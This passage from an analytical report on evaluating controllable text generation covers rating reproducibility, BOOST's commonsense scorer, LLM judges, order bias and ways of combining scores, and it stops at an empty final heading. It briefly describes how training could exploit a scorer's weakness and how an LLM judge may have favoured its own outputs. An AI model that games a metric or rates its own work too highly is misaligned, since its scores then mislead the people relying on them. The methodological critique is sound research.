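Another ReproHum experiment included systems that were much further apart. In 2022, Tal August and colleagues compared three ways of generating definitions of scientific terms at a chosen level of complexity. One generates 100 candidate definitions and chooses among them with a simple classifier (an SVM). The other two are GeDi and DExperts. Two people rated the fluency of 100 definitions from each system on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Teams at Tilburg and Groningen each repeated the ratings with two new raters.

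| System | Original | Tilburg | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |

All three pairs of raters ranked the systems in the same order. The result was more consistent than the DExperts fluency comparison, even though that comparison had 90 or more raters. This is probably because the faults were easier to see. For example, one DExperts definition of distributed computing begins "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers".

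The scores were less stable. August and colleagues concluded that the SVM reranker's definitions were close to "very" fluent, but a mean of 3.02 does not support that. The gap between GeDi and DExperts was 0.87 in the original study and 0.29 at Tilburg. Two systems that score 3.1 and 3.5 for fluency in different papers could therefore be equally fluent.

*ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which reports the Groningen repeat, describes some likely causes. The original raters were an author of the original paper and a research assistant, both with training that the paper does not describe. The new raters were a doctoral student and a linguist, both unconnected to either study, and they worked from new examples because the original instructions for fluency were not available. They agreed with each other less than the original raters had (alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.63). Both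 said that stray punctuation had spoiled definitions they would otherwise have called very fluent. One found fluency very ambiguous and counted factual accuracy as part of it, which the original raters had no reason to do because the study had a separate question on accuracy.

Results for that separate question were much harder to reproduce. In the original evaluation, both raters found an error in 16% of the SVM reranker's definitions, 33% of GeDi's and 67% of DExperts'. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team at the University of Bucharest obtained 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between systems disappeared. Raters could look things up online, and some may have done so more thoroughly than others. A stable result for one quality therefore doesn't guarantee a stable result for another, even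 with the same systems and number of raters.

### Many raters who cannot tell the difference

Adding raters makes an average more precise, but not more accurate if the raters don't notice what matters. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained crowd workers whether passages came from a person or a machine. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes of at least 100 words, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". People wrote some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or GPT-3 generated the rest.

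Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. There were 1,950 judgements for each model, so the GPT-3 figure has a margin of error of about two points, and another group of untrained workers would probably get a similar average. Agreement between individuals was close to zero, and about half of the answers were "definitely", even though the GPT-3 group did no better than chance.

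The workers' explanations suggest that many were looking for the wrong things. Clark and colleagues labelled 150 explanations from the GPT-3 tests, and 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, while 25% concerned content. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. Models like GPT-3 rarely make errors of form, so readers have to pay attention to meaning to find their faults.

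Brief training helped little. Clark and colleagues tested three kinds on another 1,170 workers: advice on what to look for, three practice passages with explained answers, and three practice pairs of human and machine text. Accuracy rose to 55% at most. Only the practice passages produced a significant improvement overall, and none of the methods did so consistently across stories, news and recipes.

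The task was to identify the author, which is different from rating quality. If GPT-3's passages were as good as the human ones, raters would be correct to score them equally. But the focus on form is also a concern for commonsense ratings. A hurried reader could easily approve "A ball runs after a dog in the park" (output C) because its grammar is fine. Clark and colleagues advise against small evaluations with little rater training, and suggest testing how useful a text is for some real purpose instead of how human it seems.

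### Results from 26 repeated evaluations

ReproHum first found that most evaluations could not be repeated, because details were missing, the design had flaws or the researchers did not reply to questions. The DExperts paper is typical in that it does not report agreement between raters, and Dinkar and colleagues could not find out how many people took part. Conferences now ask for checklists of such details, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of recent text generation papers, notes that researchers fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check them.

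By 2025 the project and its associated shared tasks had results for 26 evaluations, each repeated once or twice. Belz and colleagues summarise them with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. They call a value up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. Eight of the 26 evaluations had good values, 13 medium and 5 poor. The coefficient was 22 for the DExperts fluency comparison and 27 for August and colleagues' fluency ratings.

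The coefficient measures whether scores stay the same, not whether conclusions do. August and colleagues' fluency ratings did slightly worse on it than the DExperts comparison, even though every repeat ranked the systems in the same order. The share of pairwise rankings that stay the same across repeats is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know which system is better, as Belz and Thomson say.

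Some features of an evaluation were associated with lower (better) coefficients. Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more raters, 13 had a coefficient below 23. Seven of the nine evaluations with a coefficient below 11 gave raters at most three answers to choose from. The average coefficient was 16 when raters compared texts and 23 when they scored them one at a time. The two worst coefficients came from asking raters to count things, such as repetitions in a text.

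These patterns come from 26 dissimilar evaluations, several of them from the same papers, so they do not show the effect of changing only the number of raters or answers. The DExperts comparison had many raters, offered three possible answers and showed texts side by side, but still got only a medium result. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out that results may differ because of the particular raters or texts sampled, or because of poor experimental practice. One repeat cannot show which explanation is right, so it is better to run two or more.

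### Has anyone repeated a commonsense rating?

None of the 26 evaluations is a commonsense rating of CommonGen sentences, and there appears to be no published repeat of the GeLaTo or BOOST ratings. The closest case is *It's not Rocket Science* (Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz, 2021), which is about how well models interpret idioms and similes in stories. People judged whether a continuation of each story was plausible, answering yes or no.

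Two laboratories repeated these judgements. Across the original and both repeats, the coefficient of variation was 16 for similes and 18 for idioms, in the middle of Belz and colleagues' medium range. One of the repeats, *Same Trends, Different Answers* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2023), supported the original comparisons between systems but gave lower scores overall, the same pattern as in the fluency ratings of scientific definitions. These results give some reason to trust rankings based on plausibility, though the raters here could judge each continuation against a whole story, while raters of a CommonGen sentence have to imagine more of the context.

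Repeating the CommonGen ratings would require many sentences to settle the closest comparisons. GeLaTo's overall rating was only 0.06 above NADO's on a three-point scale. If 70% of each system's sentences scored 3, 20% scored 2 and 10% scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.66, and reducing the margin of error on the difference to 0.06 would require about 940 sentences per system, each rated by one person. The CommonGen test data contain enough concept sets for such a study.

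## Can software replace the human rater?

Telling apart two CommonGen systems as close as GeLaTo and NADO would take nearly two thousand human ratings, and training a system on ratings takes far more. Tian and colleagues needed commonsense scores for 1.5 million sentences to train BOOST on GPT-2, and got them from software that compares each sentence with a model of everyday knowledge. Newer studies mostly use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare texts.

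### BOOST's commonsense scorer

The scorer works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts relations from the sentence. Each consists of a head, a relation type and a tail, such as (dog, AtLocation, park). The other types are UsedFor, CapableOf and PartOf.
2. COMET, a model trained to complete everyday facts, receives the head and the relation type and returns 128 plausible tails.
3. An embedding model turns all the tails into vectors. The relation's score is the highest cosine similarity between the extracted tail and any of COMET's.
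4. The sentence's score is the average over its relations.

Output C, "A ball runs after a dog in the park", might be scored as follows. The completions and similarities are invented.

| Extracted relation | Closest completion | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (ball, CapableOf, run after a dog) | "roll down a hill" | 0.45 |
| (ball, AtLocation, park) | "park" | 1.00 |
| (dog, AtLocation, park) | "park" | 1.00 |

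Output C's average is 0.82. For output A, the first relation becomes (dog, CapableOf, run after a ball). If COMET generates "chase a ball" with a similarity of 0.90, A's average is 0.97. The scorer ranks A above C, but the two true statements about the park offset much of C's fault in the average. Output B ("Dog run ball park") could also score well, because (dog, CapableOf, run) is true and the scorer does not check grammar.

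Taking the lowest similarity instead of the average would give C only 0.45. Tian and colleagues tried this and found that it matched human ratings slightly less well. A single mistake in extraction or in the similarities can drastically lower a sentence's minimum score, but it affects the average less.

### How closely the score matches human ratings

Tian and colleagues compared the scorer with the average commonsense rating from three people, and tested three ways of extracting the relations. The first used GPT-3.5 with nine examples in the prompt. The second used T5, a smaller model trained on 6,000 sentences that GPT-3.5 had labelled for $12.40. In the third, two people corrected GPT-3.5's relations by hand. The comparison also included two measures that need human-written reference sentences, METEOR, which matches words, and BERTScore, which matches embeddings of words in context.

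| Measure | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| METEOR, all references | 0.214 |
| BERTScore, one reference | 0.280 |
| BERTScore, all references | 0.302 |
| BOOST's scorer, T5 relations | 0.284 |
| BOOST's scorer, GPT-3.5 relations | 0.299 |
| BOOST's scorer, hand-checked relations | 0.365 |

Noise in the ratings cannot explain such low figures. The raters were fairly consistent: the average of three ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.86, so a perfect measure could have reached a correlation of about √0.86 = 0.93.

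Correcting the relations by hand raised the correlation to just 0.365, so extraction errors explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest must come from later steps or from what the four relation types leave out. Tian and colleagues note that the types do not cover cause and effect or the order of events, and that the similarities sometimes differ from human judgement.

The scorer's main advantage over BERTScore is that it needs no references, so it can score outputs for concept sets that nobody has written sentences for, such as those in BOOST's harder second dataset. The gap between the correlations of 0.284 and 0.302 is too small to show that either measure is more accurate. The paper does not state how many sentences these correlations are based on. If it was the 350 with hand-checked relations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1.

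### When the training target is also the test

Tian and colleagues used GPT-2 to write 48 sentences for each concept set and scored them all. They then trained a small second model to predict a finished sentence's score from its beginning. During generation, the second model shifts GPT-2's probabilities towards tokens that raise the predicted score.

A higher score after such training shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the sentences make more sense. The score partly reflects commonsense but also contains a good deal of error, and optimising it can increase both. If software wrote 48 sentences for a concept set and scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.284 and a linear relationship, that sentence's expected human rating would be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average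 (0.284 × 2.2), so the score would overstate the improvement by a factor of 3.5.

Training can also exploit a particular weakness in the score. In the example above, adding a bench to output C would add the relation (bench, AtLocation, park), with a similarity of 1. The average would rise from 0.82 to 0.86, even though the output would still describe a ball chasing a dog. The paper doesn't show that BOOST learned to do this, but its automatic scores could not have ruled it out. BOLT's low perplexity raised the same problem.

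Tian and colleagues collected human ratings for this reason, and the ratings show that BOOST improved commonsense. With GPT-2, the average rating rose from 2.31 without BOOST to 2.64 with the version trained only on the commonsense score. With Alpaca, given no examples, it rose from 2.98 to 3.36. Both gains were statistically significant. A score that is unreliable for single sentences can still be a useful training signal because its errors partly cancel out over a million sentences.

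The score is much less useful for comparing systems built on different models. The next table shows it alongside the ratings from the batch that included all these systems. It is unclear from the paper which version of BOOST the raters saw, so the table gives scores for both. The first score is for the version that was also trained to include the required words.

| System | Automatic score | Human commonsense rating (1–4) |
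|---|---|---|
| A\*esque decoding | 0.469 | 3.07 |
| Alpaca, given examples | 0.552 | 3.32 |
| Alpaca, briefly fine-tuned | 0.563 | 3.27 |
| GeLaTo | 0.592 | 3.15 |
| BOOST with GPT-2 | 0.597 or 0.615 | 3.27 |
| BOOST with fine-tuned Alpaca | 0.592 or 0.611 | 3.40 |
| BOOST with Alpaca, given examples | 0.591 or 0.608 | 3.44 |

The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.2 with the first set of BOOST scores and 0.5 with the second. BOOST with GPT-2 has the best automatic score, but raters preferred Alpaca with examples, which was not trained on the score.

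### CTRLEval's fill-in-the-blank tests

*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) was an earlier attempt to score both control and quality without reference texts. It covers texts steered towards a sentiment or topic, not texts that must contain given words. It hides part of a text and measures how well PEGASUS, a model trained to fill gaps, predicts the missing part.

To measure control, the software adds a phrase such as "It was ___." to the text and compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad" filling the blank. If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the score for positive sentiment is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The final score is a weighted average over many such phrases. To measure coherence, the software hides each sentence in turn and checks how predictable it is from the others. A third score, consistency, measures how well the text fits its given opening.

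Ke and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,320 texts from four systems. These are the Spearman correlations with the average ratings:

| Quality | Task | CTRLEval | Perplexity (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentiment | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Coherence | Topic | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Consistency with the opening | Sentiment | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Consistency with the opening | Topic | 0.23 | 0.08 |
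| Control | Sentiment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Control | Topic | 0.40 | 0.11 |

CTRLEval does better than perplexity on every row, though none of its correlations is high enough to judge single texts. Its coherence measure also does not suit CommonGen, because when an output is a single sentence, hiding that sentence leaves no context to predict it from. The score then depends on how probable the sentence is by itself, so it has the same problems as perplexity.

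### How researchers use LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a written instruction, much like the one a human rater would get, rather than relations or hidden sentences. People have used such judges to answer quite different questions about steered text, as three examples show.

The USC INK Lab's CommonGen leaderboard uses GPT-4-turbo to compare a model's sentence with a human-written one, and reports how often it prefers the model's sentence or calls a tie. Two other scores measure whether the sentence includes all the concepts and whether they have the right part of speech. Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite* is a smaller version with 400 concept sets and 900 human-written sentences, and it uses GPT-4 as the judge. The leaderboard's score definitions don't include a figure for agreement with people.

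*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to give each text three separate scores from 0 to 4, for how well it expresses the target concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. Fluency covers "linguistic quality, coherence, and readability", so faulty logic could lower that score. People checked the benchmark's questions and sample answers, but the main text reports no comparison of GPT-4.1 mini's scores with human ones. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may be biased and sensitive to its prompt, and describe its scores as approximate signals.

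Some of Xu and colleagues' targets are required words, such as "hooray" in a text meant to sound enthusiastic. A simple program can check for "hooray" with almost no error, so a judge is useful only for deciding whether the word fits. Xu and colleagues warn that a judge can give too much or too little credit for such precise requirements. Reporting a word check beside the judge's score would separate whether the word appears from whether it fits.

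Sun and Meel have GPT-5.6 Luna grade a text from 1 to 4 for fluency (grammar and natural wording) and for coherence (whether it is reasonable and consistent), then return the average. Output C might get 4 for fluency and 1 for coherence, which averages to 2.5. A clumsy but sensible sentence could get the same average. Publishing the two grades separately would distinguish these cases without any extra grading.

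GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge in that study, was also one of the systems under test. It gave its own outputs an average of 2.93, the highest in the study, compared with 2.71 for the best system built on another model. It may rate its own style more highly, or its sentences may be better. Each average also covers only the outputs that satisfied the required pattern, 306 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 217 for the other system, so the two systems were not graded on the same tasks.

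Sun and Meel report no human check of the grades. But the judge received only the text, not the required words or the system's name, so missing words could not directly lower a grade. Their main comparison, between their method and XGrammar, is more reliable because both used the same models and completed all 500 tasks. The judge gave 1.5 to XGrammar's sentence with 46 repetitions of "end" and 3.0 to the version from Sun and Meel's method, and few readers would rank them the other way.

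### Can a judge recognise nonsense?

Zhang and colleagues included deliberately damaged sentences in their study of diversity measures and ran the CommonGen evaluator on them with GPT-4o as the judge. The results for sentences written by GPT-4-turbo are a useful test of the judge because the researchers knew which sentences were bad.

| Version of the set | All concepts present (%) | Wins or ties against human sentences (%) |
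|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 58.7 |
| Three sentences, one with a paraphrase | 83.1 | 56.5 |
| Two sentences, each with one paraphrase | 75.6 | 43.6 |
| One sentence with two paraphrases, plus another sentence | 75.1 | 38.5 |
| Nonsense | 95.4 | 1.3 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 85.2 | 4.9 |
| All words shuffled | 79.6 | 0.3 |

The nonsense sentences were grammatical and contained all the concepts more often than the originals did, so they would have scored higher on coverage alone. But GPT-4o almost never chose them over human sentences, which shows that it detects something a word check cannot.

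This was an easy test, though. The nonsense included frisbees that throw dogs "sky-high", and a judge that rejects those could still miss a scene that is merely odd, such as a dog playing a game on a table. Shuffling the nouns often reversed roles, as in output C, but it also damaged the grammar ("dog throw the it"), so we cannot tell which fault GPT-4o noticed.

(The coverage column contains an oddity of its own. Shuffling a sentence cannot remove any words, but it lowered coverage from 86.5% to 79.6%. The program that recognises the concepts presumably relies on context.)

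Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the share of wins and ties fell as they added paraphrases. They concluded that diversity affects the evaluator's judgments even though its instructions do not mention it. If so, a system could lose points for repetition on a test meant to measure quality.

A simpler explanation is that the paraphrases were worse sentences. The instructions for writing them suggested the passive voice, and in one the frisbee "is eagerly caught by the dog each time it is thrown". The paraphrased sets also left out concepts more often. If GPT-4o compared one sentence at a time, repetition within a set could not have affected its judgments. Scoring each paraphrase separately from its set would show whether diversity had any effect.

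### Favouring the second option

Order bias is a better documented fault. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the diversity of two sets, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomly swapped the order.

If the better set comes second in half of the pairs, a judge that picks the second set 87% of the time can be right about at most 63% of them, however well it understands the texts. It can be right about all of the 50% where the second set is better, but it picks the first set in only 13% of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would remove the bias but also most of the data, because a judge with an overall rate of 87% could give the same verdict both times for at most 26% of pairs.

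Zhang and colleagues switched to separate scores for this reason. As further precautions, they put eight examples in the prompt, chosen from sets on which three trained people had agreed most closely, and warned GPT-4o not to assume that either set was better.

This probably reduced the bias but may not have eliminated it, because GPT-4o still received both sets together, labelled Set 1 and Set 2. Scoring each set in a separate prompt would rule out order effects. The CommonGen evaluator relies on a choice between two sentences, so it is open to the same bias unless it balances their order. The 87% figure comes from a question about diversity, so the bias may be weaker when one sentence is plainly nonsense.

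### Human agreement as the benchmark

A judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. GPT-4o matched trained people's judgments of diversity 80.6% of the time, while two of those people would be expected to agree about 73% of the time. At that level of agreement, even a judge that always sided with the majority could match individuals at most 86% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore about as good as one of the people at rating diversity in well-written sentences. However, the 80.6% figure has a margin of error of nine points and is the best result from six temperature settings tested on the same pairs.

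Among the studies of steered text, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* provides the strongest check on whether software can judge fluency. OLMo2-32B agreed with the researchers 85% of the time. Many of the texts had obvious faults, such as endless repetition, so agreement could be lower among systems that all write well. The comparison also does not show how often two outside readers would have agreed.

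There is less evidence on plausibility. GPT-4o could recognise extreme cases in the test with nonsense sentences, but the test did not compare its judgements with human ratings. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* had people rate how likely a conclusion was, which is a closely related task, and the divergence it found is a reason for caution.

Even a judge that ranks systems correctly may use the scale differently from people, and LLM judges tend to give higher scores than people do. An average of 3.2 from a judge is not equivalent to 3.2 from human raters, so a paper that mixes the two in one table could rank the wrong system first.

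Researchers could test an automatic commonsense judge for CommonGen on sentences that people have already rated, giving it the same instructions the raters had. Tian and colleagues' raters correlated with one another at 0.67. If the judge's single ratings correlated about as well with those of individual raters, it could stand in for one of them on similar sentences. BOOST's scorer falls well short of that level, correlating at 0.28 even with the average of three raters.

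The test should include pairs like outputs A and C, which differ only in who does what, and sentences from the systems the researcher wants to compare. It also needs to be large, because using 400 pairs instead of 70 would reduce the margin of error on 80% agreement from nine percentage points to four. A judge that passed would still need retesting if its model or prompt changed, or if someone trained a system to get high scores from it.

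## Can scores be combined, or compared across papers?

Most papers on controllable text generation report several scores for each system, and one system rarely leads on all of them. To name an overall winner, someone must combine the scores or decide which ones matter most. Comparing it with earlier systems also requires knowing that the other papers measured the same things in the same way.

### Four imaginary systems

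Suppose four systems each write one output for every concept set. For *dog, run, ball, park*, they produce:

- **Lists the words:** "Dog run ball park."
- **Repeats a template:** "The teacher wrote the words dog, run, ball and park on the board."
- **Shuffles the words:** "Park a the after ball runs in a dog."
- **Drops a word:** "A dog chases a ball in the park."

The table below is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. A system passes coverage only if its outputs contain all the required words. Self-BLEU compares outputs for different concept sets.

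| System | Coverage | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Commonsense rating | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the words | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Repeats a template | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Shuffles the words | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Drops a word | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The three systems that pass coverage are all useless in practice, and only the one that fails it is worth repairing. The template passes the commonsense rating because teachers do write words on boards. It would do worse on a form like GeLaTo's, where raters judge whether the sentence uses the words meaningfully.

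Counting how many tests each system passes does not help much. The template and the system that drops a word tie because each fails one test, but a client who requires a specific term would reject the system that drops a word, and anyone who had to read fifty outputs would reject the template.

### Averages and products

Suppose the four systems also have numerical scores for quality and diversity. In this invented example, quality is the share of sentences that raters accept as fluent and sensible, and diversity is one minus self-BLEU.

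| System | Average coverage | Quality | Diversity | Average of the three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the words | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.045 |
| Repeats a template | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.080 |
| Shuffles the words | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.019 |
| Drops a word | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.540 |

The system that drops a word ranks first by both the average and the product, but the product reverses the order of the other three. The choice of coverage formula matters even more. If coverage is the share of outputs with all the required words, the system that drops a word scores 0 instead of 0.75. Its average falls to 0.57 and its product to 0, which moves it from first place to last even though no outputs have changed.

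An average lets a high score make up for one near zero, which is how shuffled words come second. A product prevents this, but it is very sensitive to small changes in low scores. Raising quality from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the product, although the difference could easily be noise. A product also hides which score was low, since 0.9 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.9 are equal.

The CommonGen evaluator's overall score is a product whose factors include coverage and the share of sentences that win or tie against human ones. The damaged sentences from Zhang and colleagues show why a product is better than an average. Their nonsense sentences had 95.4% coverage and a 1.3% win-or-tie rate, while their sentences with shuffled nouns had 85.2% and 4.9%. Averaging the two rates gives 48% for the nonsense sentences and 45% for the shuffled ones, which look like the scores of mediocre systems. Multiplying them gives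 1.2% and 4.2%, which are suitably low and rank the shuffled sentences higher.

Perplexity is harder to include because it has no upper limit, so it needs rescaling first. One common method gives the best system in the comparison a 1 and the worst a 0, which means that adding a system can change how the others rank. Suppose system X has a coverage of 0.90 and a perplexity of 60, while system Y has 0.80 and 40. After perplexity is rescaled, X averages 0.45 and Y averages 0.90. If a third system with a perplexity of 1,000 joins the comparison, X's rescaled perplexity rises from 0 to 0.98, and its average rises to 0.94, while Y's stays at 0.90.

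Rankings can also change depending on how researchers combine several measurements of one property. Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers to check whether texts expressed the requested sentiment. When they averaged the three scores, Prior CTG, which steers GPT-2 with learned prefixes, came first with 92.6% and GeDi third with 91.2%. When they took a majority vote on each text, GeDi came first with 97.4% and Prior CTG third with 92.4%. GeDi scored only 81% on one classifier, which lowered its average but did not affect the vote on texts where the other two agreed.

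### Dividing diversity by perplexity

In April 2026, Cedro and Martens proposed a ratio for evaluating written explanations of AI predictions:

ratio = (distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

A higher ratio is better. Repetition lowers the numerator, and unpredictable text raises the denominator. They applied the ratio to the two explanations of a credit decision whose perplexities they had measured, one written in connected prose and the other as a list of factors. The table also includes a meaningless text that they wrote to show how easily such text can score well on standard measures. It contains the words "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The ratio for this text and the whole last column are calculated from their figures.

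| Text | Distinct-2 | Perplexity | Ratio | Ratio without the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected prose | 0.92 | 15.10 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| List of factors | 0.62 | 4.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Meaningless text | 0.94 | 17.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The prose scores better than the list only because of the square. Cedro and Martens use the square to penalise repetition more heavily, which is reasonable, but they don't explain why the penalty should be exactly that strong. The ratio also fails to separate the prose from the meaningless text. Across six datasets, it did give explanations built from templates worse scores than freely written ones, which is part of what it was intended to do. It is only one of seven measures they propose.

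The ratio is a poor fit for CommonGen. A nine-word sentence rarely repeats a word pair, and outputs A to D from the running example all have a distinct-2 of 1. When distinct-2 is 1, the ratio is 1/ln(perplexity), so it ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does.

Longer texts have a different problem, because ln(perplexity) approaches zero as a text becomes completely predictable. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.50 for text made by always picking the most probable token. At that perplexity, a looping text needs a distinct-2 of only about 0.36 to outscore the connected prose.

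### Comparing a set of outputs with human text

Montahaei and colleagues wanted a single score that would fall if either quality or diversity was poor. Their measure, MS-Jaccard, compares how often each n-gram occurs per sentence in generated and human texts. For each n-gram length, it adds up the smaller of the two frequencies for every n-gram and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The final score is the geometric mean of these results.

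Suppose "in the park" occurs in 40% of human sentences and "on the beach" in 20%, while a generator writes "in the park" in 90% of its sentences and never writes "on the beach". For these two phrases alone, the score is (0.4 + 0)/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.36. Overusing one phrase and omitting the other both lower the score.

Their image caption results include a real reversal. They compared RankGAN, which is trained against a second model that ranks its sentences against human ones, with a model trained only to predict the next word.

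| Model | BLEU-4 against human captions (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more diverse) | MS-Jaccard-4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | 0.507 | 0.425 | 0.322 |
| RankGAN | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.224 |

RankGAN scores better on BLEU, used here to measure quality, but worse on diversity and on the joint measure. A weighted average of BLEU and one minus self-BLEU would put RankGAN ahead only if BLEU had more than about 72% of the weight. MS-Jaccard doesn't require a weight, but a low score does not show whether quality or diversity is low. It also counts a sensible sentence with unusual wording as unlike human text.

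### Plotting quality against diversity

Researchers can also keep the scores separate by running each system at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity, which gives each system a curve instead of a point. Montahaei and colleagues credit this method to Caccia and colleagues (2018), who used it to show that ordinary next-word training beat the adversarial methods of the time.

Comparing systems by their quality-diversity curves reduces the risk that the choice of settings will mislead. Suppose system X has higher quality than system Y at every level of diversity, but X's developers test at a high temperature and Y's at a low one. X might score 0.60 for quality and 0.75 for diversity, and Y 0.85 and 0.35. On quality alone, Y would wrongly look far better. If the curves cross, neither system is better overall, and the choice depends on how much diversity the user needs.

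If a plot of quality against diversity uses self-BLEU to measure diversity, errors will still count as variety. Temperature can also change how many required words a system includes, so a plot that shows only quality and diversity could favour a system that omits them. Plotting only the outputs that contain every required word would fix this, provided the paper also reports how many outputs it excluded.

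### How many outputs pass every test?

Separate averages do not show how often a system gets everything right in the same text. Lorandi and Belz tested this by requesting a sentiment and a topic together, such as a positive text about sport. For each property they took a majority vote of three classifiers, then counted the texts that were right on both. These are the results for four of the set-ups, in percent, with the product of the two separate rates added:

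| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Average | Both right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| LLaMa2 70B, instruction only | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Prior CTG met both requirements in only 54% of its texts, even though its average score was 75%. Earlier papers usually reported the average.

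The joint rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates, and it can't be less than their sum minus 100%. For Prior CTG, this puts it between 50.4% and 64.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives the exact joint rate if failures on one requirement are unrelated to failures on the other, and the product is within two points of the joint rate for every system in the table.

Multiplying pass rates to estimate how often outputs pass every test assumes that the tests are independent, which may not be true of required words and commonsense. Leaving out an awkward word can make a sentence more sensible, which would push the joint rate below the product. A difficult concept set can cause both kinds of failure at once, which would push the joint rate above it. If a system passes each of three tests, for required words, fluency and commonsense, 90% of the time, between 70% and 90% of its outputs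 pass all three.

Joint rates can also rank systems differently from averages. Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, system X includes all the words in 80 and makes sense in 80, but does both in only 60. System Y does both in 75 and neither in the other 25. X has the higher average, 80% to 75%, but Y produces 15 more outputs that meet both criteria.

To calculate a joint rate, researchers must apply every test to the same outputs. Diversity needs a separate score because it is a property of a set, but researchers can measure it only among the outputs that pass, so that shuffled words don't count as variety. The sets should be the same size because self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows.

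### Eight published scores and their reruns

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their control scores with those in the systems' original papers, because both used the same set of openings. The scores are percentages of texts with the requested property:

| System and property | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
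| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the columns is only 0.31, which is not statistically significant, though with eight pairs it would have to reach about 0.71 to be significant. All eight scores concern sentiment or topic, so they do not show how well published coverage scores would hold up.

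Some of the pairs were not measured under the same conditions. The original papers each used one classifier, while the rerun averaged three. CAT-PAW's gain on topic may come from an easier test. Lorandi and Belz could match only one of their four topics, science and technology, to topics that CAT-PAW accepts, and systems generally did best on that topic.

DExperts has by far the largest gap, and its rerun score is suspicious. With two possible sentiments, a system that ignores the request will average 50%, which is chance level, whatever it writes. If 70% of its texts are positive, for example, it scores 70% when asked for positive texts and 30% when asked for negative ones.

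The settings suggest a cause. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, give each possible next token this score before converting the scores to probabilities:

score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the base model's score for the token, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2 or −3.2, depending on the direction. The rerun's appendix lists α as 0.0, which removes the second term and leaves plain GPT-2. In the original paper, unsteered GPT-2 wrote positive texts 50.02% of the time on the same kind of opening.

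If the appendix records the setting that Lorandi and Belz actually used, their 50.5% is a fair score for unsteered GPT-2 but does not measure DExperts, and their fluency and diversity scores for DExperts would also describe unsteered text. Without this pair of published and rerun scores, the correlation between the two sets rises from 0.31 to 0.74, just short of significance for seven pairs. The study still shows that scores change when conditions change, but its weak overall correlation depends heavily on one doubtful result.

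Multi CTG needs the same check. It scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on four topics and 12.5% on both together, almost exactly the 50%, 25% and 12.5% expected by chance. Either the control had no effect or the software compared the texts with the wrong requests, though the listed settings show no obvious fault.

### Rerunning a system with its original code

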